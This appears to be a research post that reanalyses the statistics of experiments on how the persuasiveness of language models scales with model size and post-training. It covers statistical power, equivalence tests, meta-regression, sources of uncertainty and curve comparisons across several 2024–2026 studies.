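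The non-significant result is still mild evidence for a curve that flattens. The test would be non-significant 95% of the time if the two models were equally persuasive, compared with 31% to 49% if the curve were right, so the result is two to three times as likely if there is no gap. Even this overstates the evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues ran many such comparisons and highlighted small models that did well. With a power of 50% to 70%, several comparisons would be non-significant by chance even if the curve were right.

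To show that two models are about equally persuasive, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. For Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus, that interval would extend about 3.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Even if the two models had scored the same, the experiment could have ruled out only gaps larger than that, and 3.2 points is more than the expected gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

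The papers' wording is stronger than these comparisons justify. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that the commercial models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The published version has "only slightly more persuasive" in the results section but keeps "barely" elsewhere. By their own slope, a tenfold reduction in parameters lowers the persuasive effect by 2.9 pp, half the average effect.

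### Two comparisons of commercial models

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, one of the first reports that larger models persuade better. The study compared five Anthropic models with human writers, using 3,832 participants and 56 claims on topics such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, where the researchers expected opinions to be less settled. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated their support again. Three people rated each argument.

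Anthropic divided the models into a compact class (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and a frontier class (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). In both classes, each new generation scored higher than the last, which the company called a clear scaling trend. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the five, and its score did not differ significantly from the human writers' score.

Having few raters for each of many arguments was a good choice, because chance differences between messages then matter much less than in the 24-model experiment. Anthropic used four prompts, so if each model wrote one argument per claim and prompt, it produced 224 arguments, which received 672 ratings. If we treat the ratings as independent, a comparison of two models would have 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations of the change in ratings.

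The evidence for a trend is nevertheless thin. If all five models were equally persuasive, both classes would come out in the right order by chance one time in twelve (1/2 for the pair times 1/6 for the three). The chart's error bars show one standard error, so they cover the true value only about 68% of the time. When two of these bars just touch, the difference has a p-value of about 0.16, but a reader used to 95% intervals might think it significant. Successive generations also differ in training data and methods as well as size, and Anthropic didn't disclose the sizes, so a real trend would show that newer models persuade better but not that size is the reason.

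*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is a more recent comparison with many more people per model. It reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. People talked with a chatbot about a $15 minimum wage or about in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots always argued against the minimum wage increase and for the tuition policy. In the second, in November 2025, they argued against whatever view the participant held. The table shows the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, compared with a placebo group, with standard errors in brackets.

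| Model | Experiment | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) |
| Grok 4 | August | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 19.3 (12.1) | 16.7 (1.4) |
| GPT-5 | November | 15.8 (6.7) | 14.5 (1.4) |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.2 (10.0) | 13.6 (1.4) |
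| Grok 4 | November | 12.0 (7.1) | 10.7 (1.4) |

These effects are based on how many people take a side, so they are not comparable with the percentage-point effects in the scaling experiments, which are based on average answers on a 0 to 100 scale.

In August, each model had about 2,000 participants, or 1,000 per issue. The standard errors in the table are for comparisons with the placebo group, so they include that group's sampling error, which cancels when we compare two models. Without it, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.6 points on immigration and 1.3 on the minimum wage. Of the 12 pairs (six on each issue), four differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, and all four involve Claude. After a strict correction for making 12 comparisons, only Claude's lead over GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage remains statistically significant.

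Chen and colleagues also report results on the original five-point scale, where Claude's lead over Grok is about 3.3 standard errors on each issue, compared with 2.3 to 2.4 for the yes-or-no version. Reducing the answers to two categories discards information, and making up for it here would take roughly twice as many participants. Claude's lead on the five-point scale is 0.12 points, or 3% of the scale's range, which is about what a tenfold increase in parameters adds in the 24-model experiment. The study therefore had enough participants to separate the best model from the worst, but not to rank the ones in between.

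The November experiment shows how the method of analysis can hide a gap between models. The standard error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on immigration is 12.1 points, nearly nine times as large as on the minimum wage. Claude moved 31.4% of the immigration policy's opponents to support it but only 7.1% of its supporters to oppose it. Chen and colleagues treated these two results as a sample from a wider population of possible results, and an average estimated from only two such different values is very uncertain. The simpler method in their original plan would have given a standard error of about 1.6 points.

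The wider error is appropriate for predicting how Claude would do on a new issue. It is misleading for comparing models, because all four did much better with opponents of the immigration policy than with its supporters. Claude's lead over Grok, calculated separately for each issue and side, was 2.2, 12.3, 6.0 and 6.8 points, which averages 6.8 points with a standard error of about 2.1. Someone who compared the overall averages and treated their errors as independent would get a standard error of 5.9 and conclude that the two models might well be equal.

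The gap between two models also depends on the prompt. In the August experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4.1 by 1.4 points with a simple instruction to persuade and by 6.5 points with a prompt to rely on facts and evidence, mostly because GPT-4.1 did worse with the second prompt. A study with a single prompt could measure either gap precisely and still give a poor idea of how the two models compare in general.

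### How other 2026 studies chose their sample sizes

Most persuasion experiments don't compare model sizes, and their sample sizes are based on the larger effects they aim to detect. Three studies from 2026 report their sample-size calculations in enough detail to compare. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether a chatbot persuades less when people know that it is an AI or that it has instructions to change their minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether warnings of political bias make ChatGPT less persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, compared texts by GPT-4 and by three versions of a small model, each with one more stage of training than the last.

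The table gives effects in standard deviations. With σ = 30, the expected gap is about 0.10 for a tenfold increase in parameters and 0.03 for a doubling. The last column is calculated from the planned numbers.

| Study | Planned effect | Assumed R² | People per group | Planned power | Gap between two groups found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0.20 | 0.45 | 500 | 97.8% | 0.13 |
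| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.15 | 0.50 | 500 | 90% | 0.13 |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | 0.33 | none | 146 | 95% | 0.33 |

All three plans are suited to detecting effects larger than the difference between neighbouring model sizes. With 500 people per group and the precision that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved, an experiment would have about 65% power to detect a tenfold difference in parameters and 11% to detect a doubling.

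The first answer explained about as much of the variation as they had assumed, and knowing the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, more than the 4.9 points they had planned for. They also planned an equivalence test with a margin of 3.7 points for the label that only identified the chatbot as an AI. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any effect of the label was small. Hackenburg and colleagues would have needed a similar equivalence result to show that Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus were about equally persuasive.

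DiGiuseppe and Robison assumed an R² of 0.50, but their final regression explained only 15.6% of the variation, even with the topic and the warnings included. Their design probably contributed. They admitted only people who already agreed at least moderately with an economic misconception, and when everyone starts from a similar position, their first answers can't predict much about their later ones. With the actual R² and 536 people per group, the power to detect an effect of 0.15 was about 76% instead of 90%, and restoring it would have taken nearly 800 people per group. The study still found its main effect, because the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations. DiGiuseppe and Robison say they had "no scientific justification" for choosing 0.15, except that a smaller reduction would leave ChatGPT very persuasive.

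The calculation by Dalmiere and colleagues has two weaknesses. First, they took their expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations from an earlier debate experiment, in which GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without it. That result is weak evidence of how much one more stage of training should add to a model. Second, the 95% power applies to an overall test of whether any of the five groups differ, but all their hypotheses concern specific pairs. For one pair with a true difference of 0.33 standard deviations, 146 people per group give a power of about 80%.

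They recruited slightly more people than planned. The last training stage added 0.03 standard deviations (95% interval about −0.18 to 0.24), which was not significant. They write in the abstract that this stage "provided no additional benefit", but the data are compatible with a moderate benefit, and they point out in the discussion that a non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence.

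Smaller studies can detect only very large gaps. The power analysis for *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in voice conversations, gave a minimum of about 70 people per group, and the researchers planned for about 80. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which tested whether talking with a language model shifts people's values, had 50 per group. At that size, comparing two groups has 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.56 standard deviations, or 17 points if the standard deviation is 30. *Deflecting the Value Compass* usefully reports the minimum detectable effect next to every null result, so readers can see how large an effect it might have missed.

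## Estimating the slope across all models

The 24-model experiment had about 7% power to detect a difference in persuasiveness between Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, but it gave strong evidence that larger models generally wrote more persuasive messages. The slope is easier to detect because estimating it uses everyone who read an AI message, rather than only the people who read messages from two models, and because the largest model was more than 4,000 times the size of the smallest.

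The least-squares formula for a slope shows what each model contributes:

slope = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) × yᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count, x̄ is the average of these logarithms over all 24 models, and yᵢ is the model's estimated persuasive effect. The formula multiplies each effect by the model's distance from x̄, so the smallest and largest models affect the slope most. This average corresponds to about 6 billion parameters. The published average of 37.9 billion is higher because it is the mean of the sizes themselves, which the few largest models raise. If the estimate for Qwen1.5-7B were 1 pp too high, the slope would change by only 0.001 pp per unit of natural logarithm. The same error would raise the slope by 0.037 for Claude 3 Opus and lower it by 0.043 for Pythia-70M, the smallest model.

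The denominator measures how widely the model sizes are spread. It is about 105 for a list of sizes reconstructed from the five families' public releases. This list matches the published number of models in each class and the average size of 37.9 billion parameters. The two smallest and two largest models account for 60% of the total.

The gap between the two Qwen models also gives an estimate of the slope, but a very imprecise one. The gap has a standard error of 1.9 pp and spans 0.69 natural-log units, so the slope's standard error is 2.8 pp per unit. With all 24 models, it is 0.12 pp per unit, again counting only variation between readers. We would need about 500 times as many readers for the Qwen pair to match that precision.

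### From 720 messages to one slope

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the slope in two stages, following a plan they registered before collecting data. Hewitt and colleagues had used the same procedure for campaign ads.

The first stage estimates the effect of each message. Each issue had 72 AI messages, three from each model. A regression compares the people who read each message with the control group for that issue, and adjusts for party, ideology and political knowledge. The adjustment helps when, for instance, an unusual number of Republicans read one message. This stage produces 720 estimated effects, each with a standard error.

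Most of these estimates are very imprecise. Messages from small models had a dozen readers each, which gives a standard error of almost 9 pp. Messages from the four largest models had about 81 readers each, but the standard error is still 3.6 pp.

The second stage, the meta-regression, fits a line through the 720 estimates. A message by one of the largest models had seven times as many readers as one by a small model, and would get seven times the weight if sampling were the only source of error. But messages also differ in their true effects, with a standard deviation of 3.42 pp, and having more readers doesn't reduce this variation. The total variance is about 30²/81 + 3.42² = 23 for the large model's message and 30²/11.6 + 3.42² = 89 for the small model's, so the large model's message gets about four times the weight. Allowing for differences between models brings the weights even closer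 together.

The second stage also has to allow for the shared control groups. About 520 people per issue read nothing, and all 72 messages on the issue are measured against them. If those 520 happen to be 1 pp less favourable to the policy than the population they were drawn from, all 72 effects come out 1 pp too high. The standard error of one control mean is 30/√520, or 1.3 pp. Averaging over the ten control groups reduces this to 1.3/√10, or 0.4 pp, but an analysis that treated the 720 estimates as independent would put it at 1.3/√720, or 0.05 pp.

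To avoid this mistake, Hackenburg and colleagues included the covariances between the estimates on each issue in the meta-regression, as well as their standard errors. The covariances matter mainly for the average effect. If a control group's average is low by chance, the estimated effects of small and large models rise by the same amount, which barely changes the slope.

A simpler analysis would skip the first stage and regress the answers of all 19,487 readers directly on log model size. Its standard error for the slope would be about 0.10, a third of the published one. That would be too small for drawing conclusions about AI persuasion in general, because the readers shared 720 messages, 24 models and ten issues. The random effects in the meta-regression account for this sharing.

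### The estimate and the smallest detectable slope

The estimated slope is 1.26 percentage points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of parameter count, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.87. This equals 2.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3.

The interval is 1.22 wide, which implies a standard error of 1.22/3.92, or 0.31. The estimate is therefore four standard errors from zero. The minimum detectable slope is 2.8 × 0.31 = 0.87 per unit, or about 2.0 pp per tenfold increase. If the true slope is 2.9 pp per tenfold increase, an experiment like this one would detect it 98% of the time. If the slope is half as steep, it would do so 53% of the time.

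These figures slightly overstate the precision because they use the normal distribution, even though most of the error comes from only ten issues. A more cautious t distribution with nine degrees of freedom widens the interval to between 0.56 and 1.96 per unit, which is still clearly above zero, and raises the minimum detectable slope to about 2.25 pp per tenfold increase.

The slope estimate also held up when Hackenburg and colleagues allowed average persuasiveness to differ between model families. Many of the smallest models are from the Pythia family, so without this check, if Pythia models were less persuasive for reasons other than size, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of size. Other assumptions about the undisclosed sizes of the two commercial models gave similar results.

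### Where the uncertainty comes from

The estimated slope could have been different if the researchers had picked other issues, recruited other participants or tested other models, or if the same models had written other messages. The published standard deviations allow a rough calculation of how much each of these contributes to the uncertainty in the slope. The calculation weights all models equally, whereas the meta-regression gives somewhat more weight to models with more readers.

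Slopes vary across issues with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the average over ten issues has a variance of 0.87²/10. Models deviate from the line by 0.98 pp, which adds a variance of 0.98² divided by the spread of 105. The variance from messages is calculated the same way, after averaging over each model's 30 messages. For participants, we sum (xᵢ − x̄)² × 30²/nᵢ over all models, where nᵢ is the number of readers, and divide by 105².

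| Source | Calculation | Variance of the slope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 0.87²/10 | 0.0757 | 73% |
| Participants | sum over the 24 models | 0.0151 | 15% |
| Models | 0.98²/105 | 0.0091 | 9% |
| Messages | 3.42²/(30 × 105) | 0.0037 | 4% |
| Total | | 0.1036 | |

The square root of the total is 0.32, very close to the 0.31 implied by the published interval.

Almost three quarters of the uncertainty thus comes from having only ten issues. That share is itself uncertain, because the estimate of 0.87 has an interval from 0.52 to 1.56. Issues would be the largest source of variance at either end of the interval, accounting for about half of it at the lower end and about 90% at the upper end.

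The next table shows what changes to the design would achieve if each model still wrote three messages per issue and any new models covered the same range of sizes.

| Design | Standard error of the slope | Smallest detectable slope, per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 0.32 | 2.1 pp |
| Twice the participants | 0.31 | 2.0 pp |
| Unlimited participants | 0.30 | 1.9 pp |
| 48 models, same participants | 0.31 | 2.0 pp |
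| 20 issues, same participants | 0.25 | 1.6 pp |
| 40 issues, same participants | 0.21 | 1.4 pp |

Recruiting another 26,000 people would reduce the standard error by only about 4%. Spreading the existing participants over twice as many issues would reduce it by about 20%, and the additional messages would cost almost nothing. Each message would have half as many readers, so the first-stage estimates would look even worse, but this doesn't matter for the slope because its precision depends on the total number of readers per model rather than the number per message.

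Extra participants would make it easier to compare neighbouring models and rank individual models, but the overall slope would stay about as uncertain as before.

### Ten issues or politics in general

The calculation above treats the ten issues as a sample from a larger population of issues. Whether that is right depends on what one wants to claim.

The claim that larger models are more persuasive about politics extends to issues that nobody tested. Ten other issues would have given a somewhat different slope, and the standard error should include that variation, so the analysis has to treat issues as random. The same applies to forecasts for an election campaign, whose topics nobody knows in advance, and to comparisons with an experiment on other issues.

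The claim that larger models wrote more persuasive messages on these ten issues is narrower, and the choice of issues is no longer a source of error. The remaining three variances add up to 0.0279, which gives a standard error of 0.17. The interval for the slope shrinks to between 2.1 and 3.7 pp per tenfold increase, and the smallest detectable slope falls to 1.1 pp. This precision is enough to show that size can matter, and to tell a company that tests every new model on the same ten issues whether the latest one is above or below its earlier trend.

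Treating the issues as random also has a weakness, because Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately chose persuadable ones. The standard error of 0.31 includes the chance variation from drawing ten issues of that kind, but not the difference between them and issues on which most people have firmly made up their minds.

The slope for one new issue is much less certain than the average slope. Its 95% range is about −1.3 to 7.1 pp per tenfold increase in model size, which combines the variation between issues with the error in the average slope. The variation alone gives a slightly narrower range of −1.0 to 6.8 pp. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues plot a separate line for each issue. The messages on affirmative action had a fairly small average effect, and larger models added little. Both the average effect and the gain from size were much larger for veterans' healthcare.

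They point out that such differences might disappear in relative terms, if a larger model adds the same percentage on every issue. By a rough calculation from the published numbers, exact proportionality would make the slopes vary between issues by 1.26 × 2.32/5.77, or 0.51 pp per unit. The estimated variation is 0.87, and the lower end of its interval is 0.52. Exact proportionality would also make slopes and average effects almost perfectly correlated, but the upper end of the interval for that correlation is 0.86. Proportionality probably explains at most some of the variation, so measuring slopes in percentages would not remove the need for more issues.

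### Why meta-analyses often miss such patterns

In meta-analysis, a moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. Model size is a moderator of persuasion, so a test of the slope is a test of a moderator. Hedges and Pigott (2004), in *The Power of Statistical Tests for Moderators in Meta-Analysis*, show how to calculate the power of these tests. Power depends on the number of studies, the number of people in each, the size of the difference and the unexplained variation between studies. Tests of moderators usually have less power than tests of the average effect, as in the 24-model experiment, where the average effect is about 6.6 standard errors from zero and the slope is about four.

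Power also depends on the spread of the moderator. *Risk of bias*, a simulation study, measured how often a meta-analysis detects a difference between two types of study, such as high and low quality. With 800 studies split evenly between the types, the meta-analysis detected a true difference of 0.1 in 75% of simulations. This fell to 39% when only a tenth of the studies were of one type. With 200 studies, power was 24% for the even split and 13% for the uneven one. Testing many models of nearly the same size would similarly reduce power to detect a slope.

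Published research on AI persuasion includes far fewer studies than that. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared AI with human persuaders and found 7 studies with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants. The results varied widely, and about 76% of the variation was due to something other than sampling error. No factor was significant when tested on its own, including which language model the study used. With only 12 estimates, this is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter, and the researchers attribute the lack of significant results to the small number of studies.

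Together, the factors explained 82% of the variation between studies. The researchers take this as a sign that the model, the type of conversation and the topic all matter. That may be true, but several factors can easily fit 12 data points by chance, so the 82% deserves little more trust than the non-significant results. A single experiment that randomly assigns people to many models avoids most of these problems, because every model is tested with the same issues, questions and participant pool.

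### The slope in conversation

The UK experiments of 2024 and 2025 measured the slope for conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues count 76,977 participants across three studies, but these were 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once. The scaling analysis covers 17 models that had no special training in persuasion, and it has 22 estimates because some models appeared in more than one study.

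The researchers trained ten of the 17 models, all open-weight, for conversation on the same 100,000 dialogues, and they call these models chat-tuned. The other seven were developer post-trained, meaning the researchers used them with whatever further training the developer had given them. These included GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two releases of GPT-4o.

Size here means training compute. It ranges from about 7 × 10²¹ operations for Qwen1.5-0.5B to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, a factor of more than 60,000.

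The analysis again has two stages. The first estimates each model's effect within each study, adjusting for what participants thought before the conversation. The second fits a line through these effects, with a separate baseline for each study so that an unusually persuadable group of participants in one study isn't mistaken for an effect of model size.

| Models | Estimates | Slope per tenfold compute | 95% interval | Smallest detectable slope |
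|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 22 | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 | 0.8 pp |
| 10 chat-tuned | 12 | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 | 0.6 pp |
| 7 developer post-trained | 10 | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 | 2.1 pp |

The last column is 2.8 times the published standard error. A flexible curve did not predict significantly better than a straight line in any of the three groups. Between 2% and 4% of people dropped out before giving their final opinion, but assuming they hadn't changed their minds leaves all three slopes nearly the same.

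The chat-tuned models give the cleanest test because they all received the same further training. These are their effects in the first study, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.24 pp (0.64) |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.68 pp (0.59) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.07 pp (0.62) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.44 pp (0.50) |
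| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.89 pp (0.51) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 5.24 pp (0.53) |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.35 pp (0.55) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.26 pp (0.58) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6,300 | 7.95 pp (0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36,450 | 8.70 pp (0.31) |

The effects clearly rise overall, from about 1 pp to almost 9 pp, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Qwen1.5-7B did better than the 14B version, and the 32B version did better than the 72B one. Only three of the nine differences between adjacent rows are larger than 1.96 standard errors. Although the estimates for each model are far more precise than in the 2024 experiment, the slope is still much easier to establish than most of the differences between neighbouring models.

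The UK intervals for all 17 models and for the chat-tuned ones are much narrower than the interval for written messages, but this comparison is misleading. The UK meta-regression doesn't allow the slope to differ between issues, so its intervals leave out what was by far the largest source of uncertainty in the 24-model experiment. This matters because the first study, which provides most of the information about chat-tuned models, used only ten issues for the scaling test. (The later studies drew on 697.)

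Suppose slopes vary between UK issues by the same proportion as between US ones, about 69% of the average. With ten issues, this variation would contribute a standard error of 0.69 × 1.83/√10, or 0.40. Combining it in quadrature with the published 0.21 gives 0.45, which would make the interval for chat-tuned models roughly 0.9 to 2.7 pp. The slope would still be clearly positive, but about as uncertain, relative to its size, as the slope for written messages.

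Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation could benefit more from scale than written messages do. The slopes of 1.83 pp for conversation and 2.9 pp for written messages can't be compared directly, because the first is per tenfold compute and the second is per tenfold parameters. If we instead fit an unweighted line through the ten conversation effects in the table against parameter count, it rises by about 2.8 pp per tenfold increase, practically the same as for written messages. This comparison is rough. The same method gives 2.2 pp per tenfold compute, above the published 1.83, because the published fit also includes the second study and weights the estimates differently. The conversation and written-message experiments also differed in country and issues. Even so, we find no sign in these numbers of a steeper slope for conversation.

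### Models trained by their developers

Among developer post-trained models, the slope was 0.32 pp per tenfold increase in compute and not significant. The interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85, so it includes zero and, barely, the slope of 1.83 found among chat-tuned models. The result therefore doesn't show that scale has stopped increasing persuasiveness in the models people actually use. If the true slope were 1.83, a test this imprecise would fail to detect it about a third of the time.

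The estimate is imprecise for two reasons. The seven models span a factor of about 360 in compute, compared with more than 5,000 for the chat-tuned ones. They also scatter about twice as far around their line, by roughly 1.5 pp compared with 0.7 pp. These scatter figures can be calculated from the standard errors of the two slopes and the spread of model sizes within each study.

The pattern is unstable across the individual studies. In the second study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the same effect of 8.45 pp despite an estimated fifteenfold difference in compute, while GPT-4.5 had a much larger effect of 11.42 pp. The slope across these three models alone would be about 1.4 pp. In the third study, Grok-3 had the most compute of the four models but was less persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. The slope in that study would be about −0.7 pp.

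Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found better evidence that the two groups differ. One slope being significant and the other not doesn't show a difference, so they tested for one directly in a regression that includes both groups. The slope for developer post-trained models was 1.39 pp lower per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72. An estimate as low as 0.32 is also six or seven times as likely if the true slope is zero as if it is 1.83. Citing only the wide interval to argue that nothing has changed at the frontier omits this evidence.

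The difference is not firmly established either. The researchers had not planned the split into two groups in advance, and the interval only just excludes zero. The two separately fitted slopes differ by 1.51 pp with a standard error of about 0.79, which falls slightly short of significance. The joint regression is more precise, probably because it assumes that both groups scatter equally around their lines, and they don't seem to.

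Even if the difference is real, the line could be flat because models at its lower end have large effects, rather than because the largest models have reached a limit. In the UK experiments, Qwen1.5-72B had an effect of 6.26 pp with the researchers' training and 8.68 pp with its developer's, although the same compute was used to build the underlying model. Developer training showed no such advantage near the top of the compute range, where the researchers' version of Llama 3.1 405B had an effect of 8.70 pp and the developer-trained GPT-4o, with about the same estimated compute, had an effect of 8.43 pp.

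The joint regression shows the same pattern. Its line for developer post-trained models starts about 2 pp above the line for chat-tuned models at the size of Qwen1.5-72B, and the two lines meet at roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above GPT-4o. The flatter slope therefore comes partly from smaller models that developers had already made more persuasive. Only GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 lie beyond the meeting point, and there were no chat-tuned models of that size to compare them with.

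Differences in post-training would add only noise if they were unrelated to model size, but they would bias the slope if, for example, developers trained their largest models to be more cautious in political conversations, or trained their newest models better regardless of size. The experiments can't tell which is happening, because nobody outside the companies knows what the training involved.

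The experiments do show how large the effects of post-training can be. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 release, while the pooled slope predicts a gain of 3.19 pp from a hundredfold increase in compute. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, which was behind the study, likewise describes the gains from scale as modest next to those from post-training. In an October 2026 review of the field, Dalmiere and colleagues still relied on the UK experiments for this point and concluded that post-training and prompting matter "far more than model size alone".

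That reading is fair for the next model generation if it uses about ten times the compute, but it is too strong across the whole range of chat-tuned models. Going from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B added about 7.5 percentage points, twice the difference between the two releases of GPT-4o.

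## Telling a steady rise from a plateau

Persuasion will keep growing for as long as developers build larger models if it rises by 2.9 pp with every tenfold increase in parameters, but not if it levels off. This difference matters more for forecasting than the exact slope does, but it is much harder to measure.

To test the shape of the curve in the 24-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added curved terms to their main regression and found no significant bend. They also compared five types of curve, and the best-fitting one flattens as models get larger. Both results are expected, despite their apparent conflict, because the data are barely enough to distinguish the shapes.

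### The five curves

To compare the curves, the researchers used individual readers' answers instead of the meta-regression. They fitted each curve by nonlinear least squares, which adjusts the curve's parameters to minimize the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the answers. The curves therefore describe the average agreement among a model's readers rather than the difference from the control group.

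Judging by the published AIC and BIC, three of the curves have two parameters and the other two have three. The textbook functions with these names and numbers of parameters are below, although the researchers may have written theirs differently. In each function, y is average agreement on the 0 to 100 scale and P is model size in billions of parameters.

| Curve | Formula | What the parameters do |
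|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | y = a + b × ln P | a is the agreement at 1 billion parameters, b the gain per unit of ln P |
| Power law | y = a × P^b | a is the agreement at 1 billion, b sets the percentage gain from each multiplication of size |
| Saturating growth | y = M × P / (h + P) | M is the upper limit, h the size at which the curve reaches half of it |
| Logistic | y = M / (1 + e^(−r(P − m))) | M is the upper limit, r the steepness, m the midpoint |
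| Log-logistic | y = M / (1 + (m/P)^r) | the same three, with size on a logarithmic scale |

The log-linear curve and the power law have no upper limit, while the other three curves imply a ceiling on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the ceiling in their setting is about 12 percentage points above the control group.

A power law fitted to persuasive effects bends upward noticeably on a logarithmic axis, but one fitted to agreement is almost straight, because the models move agreement by only a few points from an already high level. If average agreement is 55 for a medium-sized model and rises by 1.26 points per unit of ln P, the power law stays within about a quarter of a point of a straight line over the whole range of model sizes. The experiment could not have distinguished the power law from the straight line with any realistic number of participants.

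Saturating growth has the opposite problem. VBD Hub's *Model Fitting using Non-linear Least-squares*, a course chapter for biologists, lists this function among the standard nonlinear forms under its usual name, Michaelis–Menten. The curve starts at zero, so a model with no parameters would leave its readers with zero agreement, but people agree with many policies before reading anything. To reach an agreement of 50 at 70 million parameters with a limit of 60, the curve needs an h of 14 million. It is then already at 59.2 by 1 billion, so nearly all of its rise comes among the smallest models. If the researchers used this form, its poor fit shows that agreement doesn't start from zero, but is little evidence about whether persuasion saturates.

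The two S-shaped curves also need some care. Boedeker (2021) describes logistic and similar growth curves as having separate parameters for the starting point, the total growth and the rate of change. A version with only three parameters usually fixes the lower limit at zero. The log-logistic curve then has its inflection, on a logarithmic axis, at half the upper limit. If the upper limit is 60, the inflection is at an agreement of 30, which is probably far below the average for any of the 24 models. Only the top of the S, where the rise slows, would then pass through the data. A good fit for this curve would be evidence of flattening, but not of a slow start followed by a steep rise.

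### How well each curve fits

| Curve | AIC | BIC | Prediction error for a left-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 187,905.62 | 187,937.14 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 187,908.47 | 187,939.99 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | 187,915.05 | 187,938.68 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 187,916.95 | 187,940.59 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 188,001.05 | 188,024.69 | 3.17 |

Lower is better in every column. The first two criteria start from the likelihood L, the probability density that a fitted curve and its scatter assign to the answers people actually gave. More flexible curves always fit the same data at least as well, so both criteria add a penalty for each of the k fitted quantities:

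AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k × ln n

With about 19,490 readers, ln n is 9.9, so an extra parameter raises the penalty by 2 points in the AIC and 9.9 in the BIC. AIC and BIC values are meaningful only when compared between curves fitted to the same answers.

The log-logistic curve beats the log-linear one by 9.4 points on the AIC but only 1.5 on the BIC. Both numbers come from the same improvement in fit, 11.4 points of −2 ln L, minus each criterion's penalty for one extra parameter. The usual conversion to odds is e^(difference/2). On the AIC, this makes the log-logistic curve about 110 times as well supported as the log-linear one, which would seem to settle the question, but on the BIC it is only about twice as well supported.

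The log-linear curve has an AIC roughly 150 points better than a horizontal line's, as estimated from the slope and the number of readers. Adding the bend improves the AIC by about a sixteenth of that amount.

The third criterion is how well each curve predicts the result for a model it wasn't fitted to. For each of the 24 models, the researchers fitted the curve to the readers of the other 23 and compared its prediction with the left-out model's average. Leaving out whole models is a good choice because a forecast is also about a model that nobody has tested yet. The average error was 1.40 points for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the log-linear and 1.39 for the plain logistic, so which curve is best depends on the criterion.

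Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance. They call it exploratory and write that the improvement over some of the other functions "is not dramatic". But they also point out that AIC differences from 3 to more than 10 count as moderate to substantial by some rules of thumb, and that a log-logistic curve is consistent with recent theoretical work in other domains. That work concerns how language models learn from examples in their prompt, which is quite different from how people respond to an argument about Medicaid.

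### Why the AIC overstates the difference

The likelihood treats the 19,490 answers as independent, although many readers share the same model and messages.

Claude 3 Opus had about 2,440 readers. If they were independent, the variance of their average response would be 30²/2,440, or 0.37. Chance differences between messages add 3.42²/30 = 0.39, and differences between models unrelated to size add 0.98² = 0.96. The total is 1.72, almost five times the variance used in the likelihood. For a small model with 350 readers, the variance rises only from 2.6 to 3.9, because sampling error was already large.

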